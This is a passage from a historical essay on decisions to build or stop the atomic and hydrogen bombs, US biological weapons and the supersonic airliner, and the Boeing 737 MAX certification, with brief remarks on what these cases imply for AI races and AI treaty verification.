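Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had helped to start the American effort, tried to appeal directly to the president. Szilard (1945), in *A Petition to the President of the United States*, asked Harry Truman not to use the bomb unless he had published detailed surrender terms and Japan had refused them. Even if Japan refused, Szilard wanted Truman to weigh the moral responsibilities himself. Seventy people, including Szilard, signed the petition on or around 17 July, the day after the first test. They wrote that the danger that had justified their work had ended with Germany's defeat.

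Szilard gave the petition to Compton, who sent it to Groves through an officer, Kenneth Nichols. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, Groves held it until August, and an aide to Stimson then filed it as secret while Stimson was still abroad. Neither Stimson nor Truman saw it. Lists from 1945 and 1946 in the same archive folder sort the signers into "Important" and "Not Important", and often record when they left the project. Gene Dannen, who transcribed Szilard's petition, thinks that officials used the lists to retaliate. This is plausible, but the lists don't show who lost a job for signing.

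### What Truman decided in 1945

Truman became president on 12 April 1945 and had his first full briefing on the bomb on 25 April. It lasted no more than 45 minutes, although Groves's memorandum ran to 23 pages. By then the factories had cost most of the project's $2 billion, the military was training a bomber unit, and its plans were well under way. Historians disagree about how much was left to decide. Gar Alperovitz and Martin Sherwin hold that Truman made a real choice among kinds of diplomacy and warfare. Robert Norris, quoted by Burr, thinks Truman's decision was "not to override previous plans", and Barton Bernstein argues that Truman never questioned the assumption that the United States would use the bomb.

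Truman's later conduct makes it harder to argue that he merely went along with others' decisions. On 10 August, the day after the bombing of Nagasaki, Groves reported that a third bomb could be ready within about a week. George Marshall, the army's chief of staff, wrote on the memorandum that nobody was to drop it without the president's express authority. That afternoon, according to a cabinet member's diary, Truman told his cabinet that he had stopped the atomic bombing because the thought of wiping out another 100,000 people was too horrible. Wellerstein trusts the diary's account in *The Most Awful Responsibility*. He also argues, against most scholars, that Truman had wrongly believed the first target was purely military. On 25 July Truman had written in his journal that soldiers and sailors, "not women and children", were to be the target.

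If Wellerstein is right, Truman reacted to Hiroshima and Nagasaki like a man who had learned something that scientists and officials could have explained to him earlier. An order from him would have been enough to stop the bombing, as it was on 10 August. Japan was close to surrender by then, so he gave up much less by stopping than he would have in July. Still, the order took effect at once, against the wishes of generals who wanted to keep up the pressure.

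### The advice against the hydrogen bomb

Four years later, the Soviet test raised the question of whether to build a much larger weapon. A hydrogen bomb, which American physicists called the Super, uses a fission explosion to start fusion, the joining of light nuclei, in a heavy form of hydrogen called deuterium. Deuterium was cheap, and if fusion could be started, a designer could make the explosion larger by adding more deuterium. The only practical limit was what an aircraft or ship could carry.

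The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the civilian agency that had taken over the weapons programme, asked its scientific advisers whether to begin an all-out effort to build the hydrogen bomb. The General Advisory Committee (1949), chaired by Oppenheimer, met on 29 and 30 October. None of the eight members present endorsed the proposal. Glenn Seaborg, the ninth member, was absent. He had written beforehand that he disliked the prospect but could not conclude that the country should hold back.

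The committee was considering a bomb with 100 to 1,000 times the energy of an atomic bomb. It would devastate 20 to 100 times the area, since the damaged area grows roughly as the two-thirds power of the energy. A single bomb might ruin hundreds of square miles. No military target was that big, and the committee concluded that the weapon would carry the policy of "exterminating civilian populations" much further than the atomic bomb had.

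Six members, including Oppenheimer and James Conant, the president of Harvard, wanted an unconditional commitment never to build it. Apart from the danger to humanity, they gave these reasons:

- It was not certain that the bomb would work, or that the Soviet Union would have one within a decade.
- If Soviet leaders wanted the bomb, an American programme would not deter them from building it.
- If they used one, the United States could retaliate about as effectively with its large stock of atomic bombs.
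- By declining to build it, the United States could set an example that put some limit on total war.

Fermi and Isidor Rabi signed a separate opinion in harsher language, calling the weapon "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light". But their commitment was more conditional. They wanted the president to invite other nations to join a pledge against developing it, and the committee's main report describes their renunciation as depending on the Soviet response. Fermi and Rabi also explained how to check such a pledge. A country could not be confident of a hydrogen bomb without exploding one, and other countries would probably detect the explosion from a distance. A state could therefore cheat in its laboratories, but it would have trouble developing a reliable weapon unnoticed.

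The committee's case depends mostly on its argument about retaliation. If the United States could respond to a hydrogen bomb with atomic bombs, it would lose little by coming second, and would have no need to race merely because the Soviet Union might. In the same report, the committee recommended high-priority studies of ways to produce more fissionable material, and more work on battlefield atomic weapons, so it was not proposing disarmament.

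Its technical forecasts were mixed. It gave a concerted American effort a better than even chance of success within five years, and the first test came three years later. It underestimated the Soviet Union, which had a deliverable two-stage hydrogen bomb within six years. It also found no economic case for smaller hydrogen bombs, but compact ones later became the standard weapons of both sides. The members were judging an unworkable design before anyone had thought of a workable one.

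### "Can the Russians do it?"

The five AEC commissioners split three to two against an all-out programme to build the hydrogen bomb. David Lilienthal, the chairman, opposed it, as did Sumner Pike and Henry Smyth. Lewis Strauss and Gordon Dean favoured it, although Dean wanted to approach Moscow privately first. Strauss wrote to Truman that a government of atheists was unlikely to give up a weapon on moral grounds.

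Congress and the military also pressed Truman to build the hydrogen bomb. Senator Brien McMahon, who chaired the congressional committee on atomic energy, told him that catastrophe was all but certain if the Soviet Union got the bomb first. The Joint Chiefs of Staff thought it would be intolerable for only the Soviet Union to have it. In November another senator, Edwin Johnson, mentioned the secret work on television while arguing for more secrecy, and after that Truman could no longer quietly reject the project.

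Truman asked three officials whether to proceed with the hydrogen bomb. *The Blueprint for Cold War Defense*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, lists them as Lilienthal, Secretary of State Dean Acheson and Secretary of Defense Louis Johnson. Acheson had listened to Oppenheimer and could not see how setting an example would persuade a paranoid adversary to disarm. Lilienthal signed the committee's recommendation to go ahead but asked to tell the president his objections.

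They met Truman on 31 January 1950, for about seven minutes. Lilienthal began to explain his doubts, but Truman cut him short. Lilienthal wrote that it was like saying no to a steamroller. According to Gordon Arneson, the State Department official who handled atomic affairs, Truman asked, "Can the Russians do it?" The three said yes, and he replied that the United States had no choice. Arneson published this years later, and Lilienthal's diary does not give the exchange in the same words, but the two accounts agree that the meeting was brief and that Truman had made up his mind.

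The reported question is a poor guide to the decision, because the committee of scientists had not disputed that the Soviet Union might be able to build the bomb. They had questioned whether a Soviet bomb would matter much, and whether an American programme would make one less likely. To test their advice, Truman would have had to ask whether the Soviet leaders would hold back if the United States did, and what would happen if they didn't. On the same day he ordered a review of national strategy in light of the Soviet Union's "possible thermonuclear bomb capability", as the National Security Council's *NSC 68* (1950) records. Fermi and Rabi had wanted him to consider the bomb as part of such a study of American aims, but he commissioned the study after making his choice.

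Truman announced only that the AEC would "continue" its work on all forms of atomic weapons, including the hydrogen bomb. A few days later he told his staff there had been no real decision to make, since the budget had settled the matter the previous autumn. He also said the country needed the bomb, if only to bargain with the Russians.

### The proposal to put off the test

At that point no one knew how to build the Super. Calculations showed that the physicists' early designs would fail, and Edward Teller and Stanislaw Ulam found a workable approach only in March 1951. The AEC scheduled the first full test for 1 November 1952 on Enewetak, an atoll in the Pacific.

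In April 1952 Acheson's State Department appointed five consultants on disarmament. Oppenheimer chaired the panel, whose members included Vannevar Bush, the engineer who had helped persuade Roosevelt to start the Manhattan Project, and Allen Dulles, deputy director of the CIA. At their second meeting they agreed to propose postponing the hydrogen bomb test. They favoured an agreement with the Soviet Union not to test hydrogen bombs. Each country could verify the other's compliance from its own territory and the open air, without sending inspectors.

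Most of the panel's reasons were military. A successful test would prove to Soviet scientists that the bomb was possible, and fallout might give them clues to its design. The United States and its allies had more cities and industrial areas large enough to be targets for a hydrogen bomb than the Soviet bloc did. The Soviet Union was short of fissionable material and would gain more from a weapon that produced a bigger explosion per kilogram. Since the United States had many more atomic bombs, it could safely wait. Bush added that Truman, who was not running again, should not make the world more dangerous for his successor three days before the election.

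Paul Nitze, the State Department's director of policy planning, replied that the Soviet Union would use a ban to catch up and then break it with a test of its own. He doubted that detection from a distance would always be enough, and was sure that Stalin would refuse inspectors. He also hoped that an American hydrogen bomb might frighten Moscow into a disarmament agreement. In October Acheson and Robert Lovett, the new secretary of defense, dismissed the proposal at a meeting of the National Security Council. Lovett suggested destroying the papers, and Truman never saw the proposal.

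Truman wanted to keep the test out of the election. He let it be known that he would welcome a short delay for "technical reasons" but would not order one. An AEC commissioner flew to Enewetak to look for such a reason, but the weather was right for 1 November and the test went ahead on schedule. The explosion was about 700 times as powerful as the one at Hiroshima, and it destroyed the island of Elugelab.

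### Could restraint have worked?

McGeorge Bundy, the panel's secretary and later President Kennedy's national security adviser, came to see the episode as a lost opportunity. In *The Missed Chance to Stop the H-Bomb* (1982) and his book *Danger and Survival* (1988), he argued that the American government never seriously explored a mutual test ban, although it could have verified one. He was defending a proposal he had helped write, but his central complaint, that Truman's advisers didn't look into a ban, fits what happened in October 1952.

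The best-known reply comes from Andrei Sakharov, who designed Soviet hydrogen bombs before he became a dissident. In his *Memoirs* (1990) he wrote that nothing could have dissuaded Stalin and Lavrentiy Beria, who ran the Soviet project, from going ahead, and that they would have seen American restraint as a trick or as weakness and exploited it. Sakharov knew how determined the leaders of the programme were, but he joined it in his twenties and took no part in Stalin's foreign policy decisions.

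| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Physicists begin organised study | 1942 | By 1948 |
| Government orders a larger effort | January–March 1950 | February 1950 |
| First major test of fusion | November 1952, too heavy for use as a weapon | August 1953, a smaller but deliverable design |
| Test of a deliverable two-stage bomb | March 1954 | November 1955 |

The dates support Sakharov on the main point. His group began work in 1948, well before Truman's announcement, so the Soviet programme was not a response to it. But Bundy may still be partly right. Within a month of the announcement, the Soviet government set firm goals for a hydrogen bomb, and its physicists found the two-stage design only in 1954, after the Americans had shown that bombs of enormous power were possible. American work may have sped up the Soviet programme, even if restraint would not have stopped it. However,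 Soviet scientists seem to have lacked the equipment to learn much from the fallout of the 1952 test, so the panel was probably too worried that the test would give them clues.

If Sakharov was right that Stalin's government would have raced whatever Truman did, the danger of waiting depended on how far the United States could fall behind before it noticed. The Americans could have stored the finished device for the 1952 test until the Soviet test of August 1953 and exploded it three months later. If deliverable bombs had followed after 16 months, as they did in reality, the United States would have had them in March 1955, eight months before the Soviet Union tested its own two-stage bomb. A faster Soviet programme, or slower work at Los Alamos during the pause, could have eliminated that lead. In the meantime the United States had more than 1,000 atomic bombs, and one that it tested in November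 1952 was slightly more powerful than the Soviet bomb of 1953. Herbert York, a physicist who ran the Livermore weapons laboratory in the 1950s, made a similar argument about the larger decision of 1950 in *The Advisors* (1976).

Sakharov's view therefore counts strongly against the idea that restraint would have prevented the hydrogen bomb, but only weakly against the panel's proposal to wait and see. A government that could detect a test and still had a large lead could risk a few months' delay without trusting Stalin. Officials without access to Soviet archives could not calculate that risk with any confidence, and the error of 1949 had taught them not to rely on reassuring estimates, but they could have asked for the calculation. Stalin died in March 1953, four months after the test. Nobody could have planned on this, but a delay until the summer would have left the decision to different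 leaders in both countries.

### Whether another president would have chosen otherwise

Every leader who faced the larger decisions went ahead, though they differed greatly in temperament and politics. Roosevelt started the atomic bomb programme, and Truman completed it and then approved the hydrogen bomb. Dwight Eisenhower kept the hydrogen bomb, even though he liked the Oppenheimer panel's later advice about candour with the public. In Britain, Clement Attlee's government decided to build an atomic bomb and Winston Churchill's decided to build a hydrogen bomb. It is hard to name a plausible American president of the time who would have renounced the hydrogen bomb after the Soviet test of August 1949. He would have faced opposition from Congress, the Joint Chiefs and much of the public, and the next Soviet test might have made him look foolish.

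The structural explanation is weaker for smaller choices. Stimson took Kyoto off the target list because he cared about the city, over the objections of Groves, who had wanted to bomb it first. A president who had received Szilard's petition and understood what the target was might have issued a clearer warning or delayed the second bomb, though Truman reportedly told Bard he had already considered a warning (Bard later denied that they had met). In 1952 a president could have put off the test for several months without cancelling anything.

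The dissenters included some of the best-informed people in the country, and they were often close to power. Oppenheimer and Fermi had advised using the bomb in 1945, so in 1949 nobody could dismiss them as habitual objectors. But the dissenters lacked a reliable way to get their reasons to the president. Groves delayed the petition, Truman cut Lilienthal off, and Acheson and Lovett set aside the panel's report. In 1954 the AEC withdrew Oppenheimer's security clearance after a hearing in which his opposition to the hydrogen bomb was part of the case against him, and its remaining advisers could see how that opposition had hurt him.

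## Biological weapons and supersonic airliners: two American decisions to stop

In September 1969, President Richard Nixon chose to continue developing a supersonic airliner, because he wanted the United States to keep its lead in air transport. In November he gave up biological weapons, although his military chiefs wanted to keep the option of making them. Congress overruled him on the airliner in 1971. The United States thus stopped both programmes while its foreign rivals continued theirs, whereas it had earlier chosen to go ahead with the hydrogen bomb.

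### The review of 1969

The United States had run a biological weapons programme since 1943. By 1969 it had stocks of pathogens to kill people, disable them or destroy crops. Nixon (1969), in *Remarks Announcing Decisions on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs*, recalled that the subject had been practically taboo when he sat on the National Security Council as Eisenhower's vice president. He ordered a full review in his first months as president.

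The staff of the National Security Council summarised the results for a meeting on 30 October. Much of the summary is about whether the weapons would be useful. A small quantity of germs could infect hundreds of square miles, but nobody could predict the effects or confine them to a target. Retaliating with germs would be slow, because the victims would first have to discover the attack and the enemy would then take time to fall ill. In an all-out nuclear war, germs would probably add nothing. Germs that disable people might help against a poorly equipped enemy, but only if the United States used them first. The stocks also decayed, and replacing 16 tons of wheat rust, a crop disease, cost $800,000 a year.

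The staff knew very little about rivals. They thought almost any industrial nation could make biological weapons, but knew of none that considered them important to its security, and they called the threat "unclear, undefined and undetectable". They doubted that American biological weapons would deter a Soviet attack or be of much use after one, so their advice didn't depend on their guess about rivals.

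The mildest of the four options in the summary was to keep only defensive research. The office of the secretary of defense recommended it, and every other agency except the Joint Chiefs of Staff agreed. Time's *Defense* reported that the Pentagon had insisted on matching Soviet capability, but by then this was the view of the generals, not the civilians above them.

Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who sent papers on the subject to Nixon's adviser Henry Kissinger, also argued that developing biological weapons could reduce the United States' advantage over poorer states. The United States already had nuclear weapons, which few states could afford. If its scientists perfected a cheap way to kill as many people, poorer states could copy it.

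On 25 November Nixon renounced all biological weapons, citing their "massive, unpredictable, and potentially uncontrollable consequences". He limited research to defence and asked the Defense Department how to dispose of the stocks. But he kept a stockpile of chemical weapons for retaliation, promising only not to use them first, because officials believed the Soviet Union was ahead of the United States in these weapons in Europe. Supporters of an American arsenal also argued that retaliating with chemical weapons would force Soviet troops to fight in the same masks and clumsy suits as American troops.

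The difference suggests that Nixon gave up biological weapons because he thought the United States could do without them whatever the Soviet Union did. If he was right, the two countries were in neither a prisoner's dilemma nor an assurance game, because the United States had little to gain by racing, whether or not the Soviet Union raced.

### A treaty without inspectors

Britain had already proposed a treaty banning biological weapons. The Soviet Union opposed it at first, then changed its position in 1971. According to *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014), American and Soviet negotiators removed the British draft's ban on research and its provisions for on-site inspection. The resulting Biological Weapons Convention prohibits countries from developing, producing, stockpiling or transferring these weapons. Governments signed it in April 1972, and it took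 effect in March 1975. The United States had destroyed its stocks by the end of 1972.

A country would have had trouble hiding a hydrogen bomb test, but it could grow germs for weapons indoors, in a plant that also made vaccines. Without inspectors, the treaty's other parties had to rely on spies, defectors and accidents to learn whether it was cheating.

### The Soviet expansion

At the end of 1971, a few months before the signing, the Soviet Central Committee approved a huge expansion of its own programme. Much of the new work took place in Biopreparat, a nominally civilian pharmaceutical organisation. In *Biohazard*, Alibek, its former first deputy chief, described more than 40 sites in Russia and Kazakhstan. FAS's *Biological Weapons* puts the workforce of the whole programme at 25,000 to 32,000, while Issues in Science and Technology's *Bioweapons from Russia* gives Alibek's figure of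 about 70,000. Leitenberg counts 40 to 50 facilities, including seven or eight plants that together could have started producing thousands of tons of agents within a year of an order.

A former weapons scientist cited in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) said that the Soviet programme had been so unproductive in the late 1960s that the military command considered ending it. Some officers argued, much as Nixon's advisers did, that nuclear weapons had made biological weapons unnecessary.

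Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist in his thirties who advised the Politburo, helped defeat that argument. Soviet biology was far behind because Stalin and Khrushchev had backed Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist who rejected genetics. Ovchinnikov wanted money for modern laboratories, and supposedly said that the Central Committee would never pay for ten drugs, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support". Nearly all the former weapons scientists whom Zilinskas and Leitenberg interviewed considered him the most influential advocate of the new programme. His chief ally in the military was General Yefim Smirnov, who ran the old programme and needed a reason to keep it going.

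Genetic engineering gave Smirnov that reason, because he could claim that the Americans would use it to make new germs. Few people in Moscow could contradict him. Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, left most military questions to the defence ministry, and secrecy was so strict that only a few officials knew the programme existed.

### What Soviet officials believed

The scientists told Zilinskas and Leitenberg that they all had to attend briefings by the KGB, the Soviet security service. The KGB assured them that the United States was still developing biological weapons and that the Soviet Union had to do the same. Some of the scientists thought this was crude propaganda. In August 1972 the Soviet health minister led a visit to former American weapons laboratories, which the government was converting to cancer research, and complained that the visit was superficial. Zilinskas is sure the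 heads of Soviet intelligence knew the United States had stopped, but he thinks they may not have told the officers and officials below them.

American agencies had encouraged the false belief. Since 1965 the FBI and the US Army had been giving Soviet intelligence misleading information about American weapons research. Even after Nixon's announcement, they used a double agent to send messages that a secret biological programme was continuing. According to Leitenberg, the National Security Council and the CIA learned of this only in early 1971, and the messages ended by the middle of that year.

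How much harm the deception did is uncertain. Leitenberg and Zilinskas wrote in their joint history that it may have led to the "massive expansion" of Soviet work on anthrax, according to Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012). Two years later Leitenberg concluded from interviews with former Soviet officials and scientists that it had not affected the decision to violate the convention. Both could be true, since the deception might have expanded the anthrax work without influencing that decision. The documents that could settle the question are still secret.

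If Leitenberg is right, Ovchinnikov and Smirnov wanted the Soviet programme for their own reasons, and the supposed American threat helped them win support for it. In that case, the Soviet decision was not a mistaken reply to an American one. This counts against the view that a state can encourage restraint by showing it, since the Soviet Union expanded its programme even though Nixon had openly stopped the American one.

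### Sverdlovsk and the cost of the cheating

In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in the Urals city of Sverdlovsk, and the wind carried them over part of the city and six villages beyond it. At least 66 people died. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, and for years Meselson found this plausible. He later led a team that investigated in Russia. *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (1994), which he wrote with his colleagues, showed that most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the plant.

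American officials had suspected a weapons accident by 1980 but had no right to inspect the plant. They learned much more in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain. Between May 1990 and July 1991, American and British leaders and diplomats pressed Moscow as many as 15 times to end the programme, without success. Boris Yeltsin, the first president of independent Russia, admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed. Three of the defence ministry's laboratories were still closed to outsiders when Leitenberg wrote in 2014.

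The violation was enormous, but it seems to have done the United States fairly little harm. By 1990 the Soviet military had tested 13 agents and ways of delivering them. Its medium bombers could not reach the continental United States apart from Alaska. FAS lists long-range missiles among the means of delivery, but Leitenberg found no evidence of a biological warhead for an intercontinental missile. He concluded that the targets would have been Europe, NATO forces there, and China. America's allies therefore bore most of the risk that Nixon had accepted.

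An American biological arsenal would have done little to protect them. NATO already relied on nuclear weapons to deter a Soviet attack, and spreading anthrax in Russia would not have cured people infected in Germany. Continued American research might even have improved the Soviet weapons. Leitenberg notes that nearly every line of Soviet research after 1972 followed work already visible in the old American programme, and that the Soviet Union apparently copied American bomblets from published reports.

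Western ignorance of the Soviet work was a more serious problem. Soviet scientists were trying to make bacteria that would resist antibiotics, and Western doctors could not prepare for strains they had never heard of. Zilinskas also thinks NATO countries would have been badly prepared for an attack on their crops and livestock. Better intelligence and more defensive research would have helped, and Nixon's decision allowed both. If the Soviet Union had used its germs in a major war, as it might have, this assessment would look complacent. No such war came, so nobody found out whether the nuclear deterrent was enough.

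### An American answer to Concorde

In November 1962 Britain and France signed a treaty to build Concorde, an airliner that would fly at twice the speed of sound. Najeeb Halaby, who ran the American aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), warned President Kennedy that the country could lose 50,000 jobs and billions of dollars in income without an American competitor. On 4 June 1963 Pan American, the leading American international airline, announced options to buy six Concordes. The next day Kennedy announced a programme to build a better supersonic airliner. The government would pay most of the development cost, up to $750 million.

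Boeing won the contract at the end of 1966 with a design that was larger and faster than Concorde and had wings that swung back in flight. The swing mechanism was too heavy, so Boeing started again with fixed wings. The Soviet Union flew its own supersonic airliner, the Tu-144, on the last day of 1968, and Concorde first flew two months later. The Americans, who had not yet finished a prototype, were clearly behind.

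By then the programme had many opponents. An aircraft flying faster than sound makes a shock wave that people on the ground hear as a sonic boom. In 1964 the FAA had military jets make 1,253 booms over Oklahoma City in six months, and about a quarter of the residents interviewed said they could not learn to live with them. An airliner that had to slow down over land would save time only on ocean routes, so its market would be much smaller. Officials still forecast sales of about 500 by 1990.

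Nixon ordered a review of this programme too. Many of the officials involved were doubtful, and a separate panel of scientists under Richard Garwin, a physicist at IBM, advised him to end it. Garwin did not oppose ambitious technology in general, and he drew up the design of the hydrogen device that the United States exploded in 1952. Nixon continued the programme and kept Garwin's report secret. In 1970 Garwin told Congress that the airliner would make as much noise at take-off as 50 jumbo jets.

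The evidence about the atmosphere was weaker. In March 1971 the physicist James McDonald testified that water vapour from the exhaust could thin the ozone layer, which blocks ultraviolet light, and cause thousands more cases of skin cancer a year. Some congressmen mocked him because he also studied reports of flying saucers. Harold Johnston, a chemist at Berkeley, argued that nitrogen oxides in the exhaust were a greater danger, but *Science* did not publish his paper until August, after Congress had voted. Estimates of the damage rose and fell for years afterwards.

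### The votes of 1970 and 1971

Doubts about the finances probably swayed more votes than concern about ozone did. Senator William Proxmire, who led the opposition, asked why taxpayers should finance an airliner that its supporters expected to be so profitable. Economists as far apart politically as Milton Friedman and Paul Samuelson opposed it. The administration repeated the arguments made in 1963, that without the airliner the country would lose exports, jobs and prestige, and Americans would fly in foreign aircraft.

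The Senate voted against further funds in December 1970, but a compromise with the House kept the programme going until the end of March. A new House rule then let opponents have each member's vote on amendments to cut funding publicly recorded. Nixon lobbied hard for the programme, but the House rejected the funds by fewer than 15 votes on 18 March 1971, and the Senate did so by 51 to 46 on 24 March.

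In May its supporters almost revived it. The House voted 201 to 197 to continue the programme with money meant for closing it. But Boeing's chairman said restarting would cost at least another $500 million, and the Senate refused. Thousands of Boeing workers lost their jobs when the programme ended, in Seattle, where a slump in airliner orders had already put many others out of work. Boeing remained free to build the airliner with private money, but it did not try.

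### What the rivals won

A Tu-144 crashed at the Paris Air Show in June 1973, killing all six people on board and eight on the ground. The Tu-144 began carrying passengers between Moscow and Alma-Ata, in Kazakhstan, in November 1977. The service ended in June 1978, after 55 passenger flights and a second fatal crash, this one on a test flight.

Concorde worked much better but still lost a great deal of public money. In 1962 the British and French governments expected to spend £150 million to £170 million on development. The bill eventually passed £1 billion, partly because of inflation. Pan American and other airlines gave up their options. Only 14 of the 20 aircraft built entered service, all with the two countries' national airlines, which flew them until 2003. British Airways made an operating profit from its Concordes in some years, but only because taxpayers had already covered the cost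 of developing them.

The British government wanted to cancel Concorde as early as 1964. But its treaty with France had no exit clause, and government lawyers warned that France could sue for heavy damages. The pressure on ministers to continue was real, but it came from the treaty their predecessors had chosen to sign two years earlier.

The Americans could not have known in 1971 how badly Concorde would do. Airlines still held more than 70 options on it, and nobody had foreseen the rise in oil prices that began in 1973. But the sonic boom was a known problem, and the United States controlled much of the market. In 1973 it banned civil supersonic flights over its land, and New York's airport authority kept Concorde out until late 1977. European companies did eventually take a large share of the airliner business from Boeing, but they did it with Airbus's subsonic aircraft.

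### Why the United States could stop

Biological weapons and supersonic airliners were both worth less than their supporters claimed, and people in government had worked this out before each decision to stop. The United States also already had an alternative to each. Nuclear weapons could deter a Soviet attack, and Boeing's 747, which entered service in 1970, carried three or four times as many passengers as Concorde at a much lower cost per seat.

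Both American programmes ended partly because people outside them could examine them and had the power to end them. Congress had to approve money for the airliner every year, so Proxmire had to win only one vote to stop it. Nixon could end the biological programme himself, on the advice of officials whose careers did not depend on it. In Moscow, by contrast, Smirnov's superiors relied on him and on Ovchinnikov to tell them what the weapons were worth.

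Neither the structural nor the personal explanation neatly fits Nixon's record. Within about two months he approved the airliner and rejected biological weapons, so fear of falling behind cannot alone explain his decisions. But a large manufacturer, unions and members of Congress supported the airliner, while biological weapons had few supporters outside the military. He may have resisted only the weaker pressure, in which case it took a legislature with different incentives to stop the airliner.

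Neither technology was decisive, which limits what anyone can infer about AI from these decisions. A country that came second in supersonic airliners lost some exports at worst, and one without biological weapons could still destroy its enemy with other weapons. Many supporters of racing in AI expect the winner to gain an advantage in nearly every industry and weapon, which would leave the loser without a substitute. If they are right, the hydrogen bomb is a better comparison. They could also be wrong, as Halaby was about supersonic airliners, but a government would have to judge whether they were right before it knew the result.

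Congress stopped the airliner by voting against its funding, but it also could not stop a privately funded lab that way. Cheating might matter more with AI than it did with biological weapons. Soviet biological weapons added little to an arsenal that could already destroy the United States, whereas a state that secretly broke an AI agreement might gain a great deal. The other parties would therefore need the kind of inspection that the negotiators left out in 1971.

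## The Boeing 737 MAX and its regulator, 2011–2020

The FAA, which promoted the American supersonic airliner in the 1960s, also decides which American airliners are safe to fly. On 29 October 2018 a nearly new Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. The FAA soon knew that flight-control software had played a part but let the model keep flying. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed in much the same way, killing another 157.

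The fullest account of the decisions is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The committee's Democratic staff wrote it, and its Republicans called it "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. But much of the evidence comes from Boeing's own emails.

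### Why Boeing kept an old design

In December 2010 Airbus launched the A320neo, a version of its main short-haul airliner with new engines that used about 15% less fuel. Boeing had been considering an entirely new aircraft to replace the 737, which dated from the 1960s. In July 2011 American Airlines, a loyal Boeing customer, ordered 260 Airbus aircraft. It also agreed to take 100 Boeing 737s with new engines, a version Boeing had not yet formally decided to build. Boeing's board approved that version, the 737 MAX, the next month. Boeing was racing a real competitor, unlike the Manhattan Project, which in 1944 mistakenly thought it was in a race with Germany.

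An updated 737 also appealed to airlines because their pilots could switch to it with little training. Boeing set out to ensure that they would need only a short computer course and no simulator time. In December 2011 it promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required simulator training. Southwest eventually had 200 firm orders and options on 191 more, so a simulator requirement could have cost Boeing almost $400 million if Southwest bought all 391 aircraft.

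Michael Teal, the chief project engineer, told the committee's staff that avoiding simulator training was a "design objective". In 2013 an engineer proposed adding a synthetic airspeed indicator, which calculates the aircraft's speed as a check on its sensors. Managers rejected the proposal because of the cost and because the device might have led the FAA to require simulator training.

### The software

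The MAX's engines were larger and sat further forward than those on earlier 737s, which tended to push the nose up when the aircraft was already climbing steeply. Boeing wrote software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to counter this by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to bring the nose down.

MCAS used one sensor at a time to measure the angle at which the wings met the air. If that sensor failed, MCAS could push the nose down in normal flight, and push it down again each time the pilots corrected it. The pilots could stop it with two switches that cut power to the stabiliser, but first they had to work out what was wrong.

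Boeing originally meant MCAS to act only in rare high-speed manoeuvres. In March 2016 Teal and Keith Leverkuhn, the head of the MAX programme, approved a change that let it also act at low speed and move the stabiliser further. Boeing did not redo its analysis of what would happen if MCAS failed. Within hours of the approval, Mark Forkner, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737, asked the FAA to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. The FAA officials who agreed did not learn of the redesign until after the first crash. The committee could not tell whether Boeing had coordinated the approval and the request.

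Forkner may not have known about the redesign either. In November 2016 he told a colleague that MCAS was "running rampant" in the simulator, and that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)". But two months later he asked the FAA to remove MCAS from its report on pilot training. He also talked one airline, reportedly Lion Air, out of giving its pilots simulator sessions, and boasted in December 2017 that he saved Boeing "a sick amount of $$$$". Prosecutors later charged him with fraud, but a jury acquitted him in 2022 after his lawyers argued that Boeing's engineers had withheld information from him.

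### Inspectors on Boeing's payroll

The FAA does not have enough specialists to check every part of a new airliner, so it delegates much of the work to authorised representatives. These are employees of the manufacturer who judge on the FAA's behalf whether a design meets its rules. When Boeing surveyed its representatives in 2016, 39% of those who replied had felt "undue pressure", and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

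In June 2013 Boeing employees decided to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new might have "a greater certification and training impact". A representative agreed to the plan. At least four representatives knew about a November 2012 simulator test in which a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, a result he called "catastrophic". FAA guidance assumed that pilots would react within four seconds. Boeing recorded the test in six internal documents, but the committee found no evidence that anyone told the FAA, and the rules did not require anyone to do so.

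Several people at Boeing did raise the problems that later mattered, or warned about the pace of production:

| Date | Concern | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | A representative asked whether one faulty sensor could set off MCAS | Boeing kept the single sensor |
| June 2016 | A representative asked what MCAS would do with a false reading | A colleague wrongly told him it would shut down |
| June 2016 | An engineer asked whether repeated activation was a safety problem | A colleague thought not, though he saw that a pilot might end up far out of trim |
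| June 2018 | Ed Pierson, a supervisor at the MAX factory, warned that schedule pressure was harming quality | Boeing continued to speed up production |

Pierson said he told Scott Campbell, the head of the 737 programme, that the armed forces would stop work over such problems. He said Campbell replied that the military was "not a profit-making organization". This is the only one of the four exchanges in which anyone openly weighed money against safety. In the others, engineers asked good questions and their colleagues reassured them too quickly.

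Nobody senior seems to have put the answers together. Teal told the committee that when he approved the redesign, he did not know that MCAS relied on one sensor, that it could activate repeatedly, or that the test pilot had taken ten seconds to respond. He had the final say on important design decisions, but no engineers reported to him. Boeing had given him restricted stock options after the first flight to thank him for keeping to the schedule.

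### Fifteen more crashes

On 6 November 2018, eight days after the Lion Air crash, Boeing sent airlines a bulletin about false sensor readings. The next day, the FAA issued an emergency directive telling pilots to handle the resulting dive as they would any runaway stabiliser. Neither document mentioned MCAS. FAA officials had named it in a draft but removed it because they thought an unfamiliar term might confuse pilots in an emergency. Mica Endsley, a former chief scientist of the US Air Force who studies how people use machines, objected that the directive left pilots unable to recognise the fault and did not require them to train for it.

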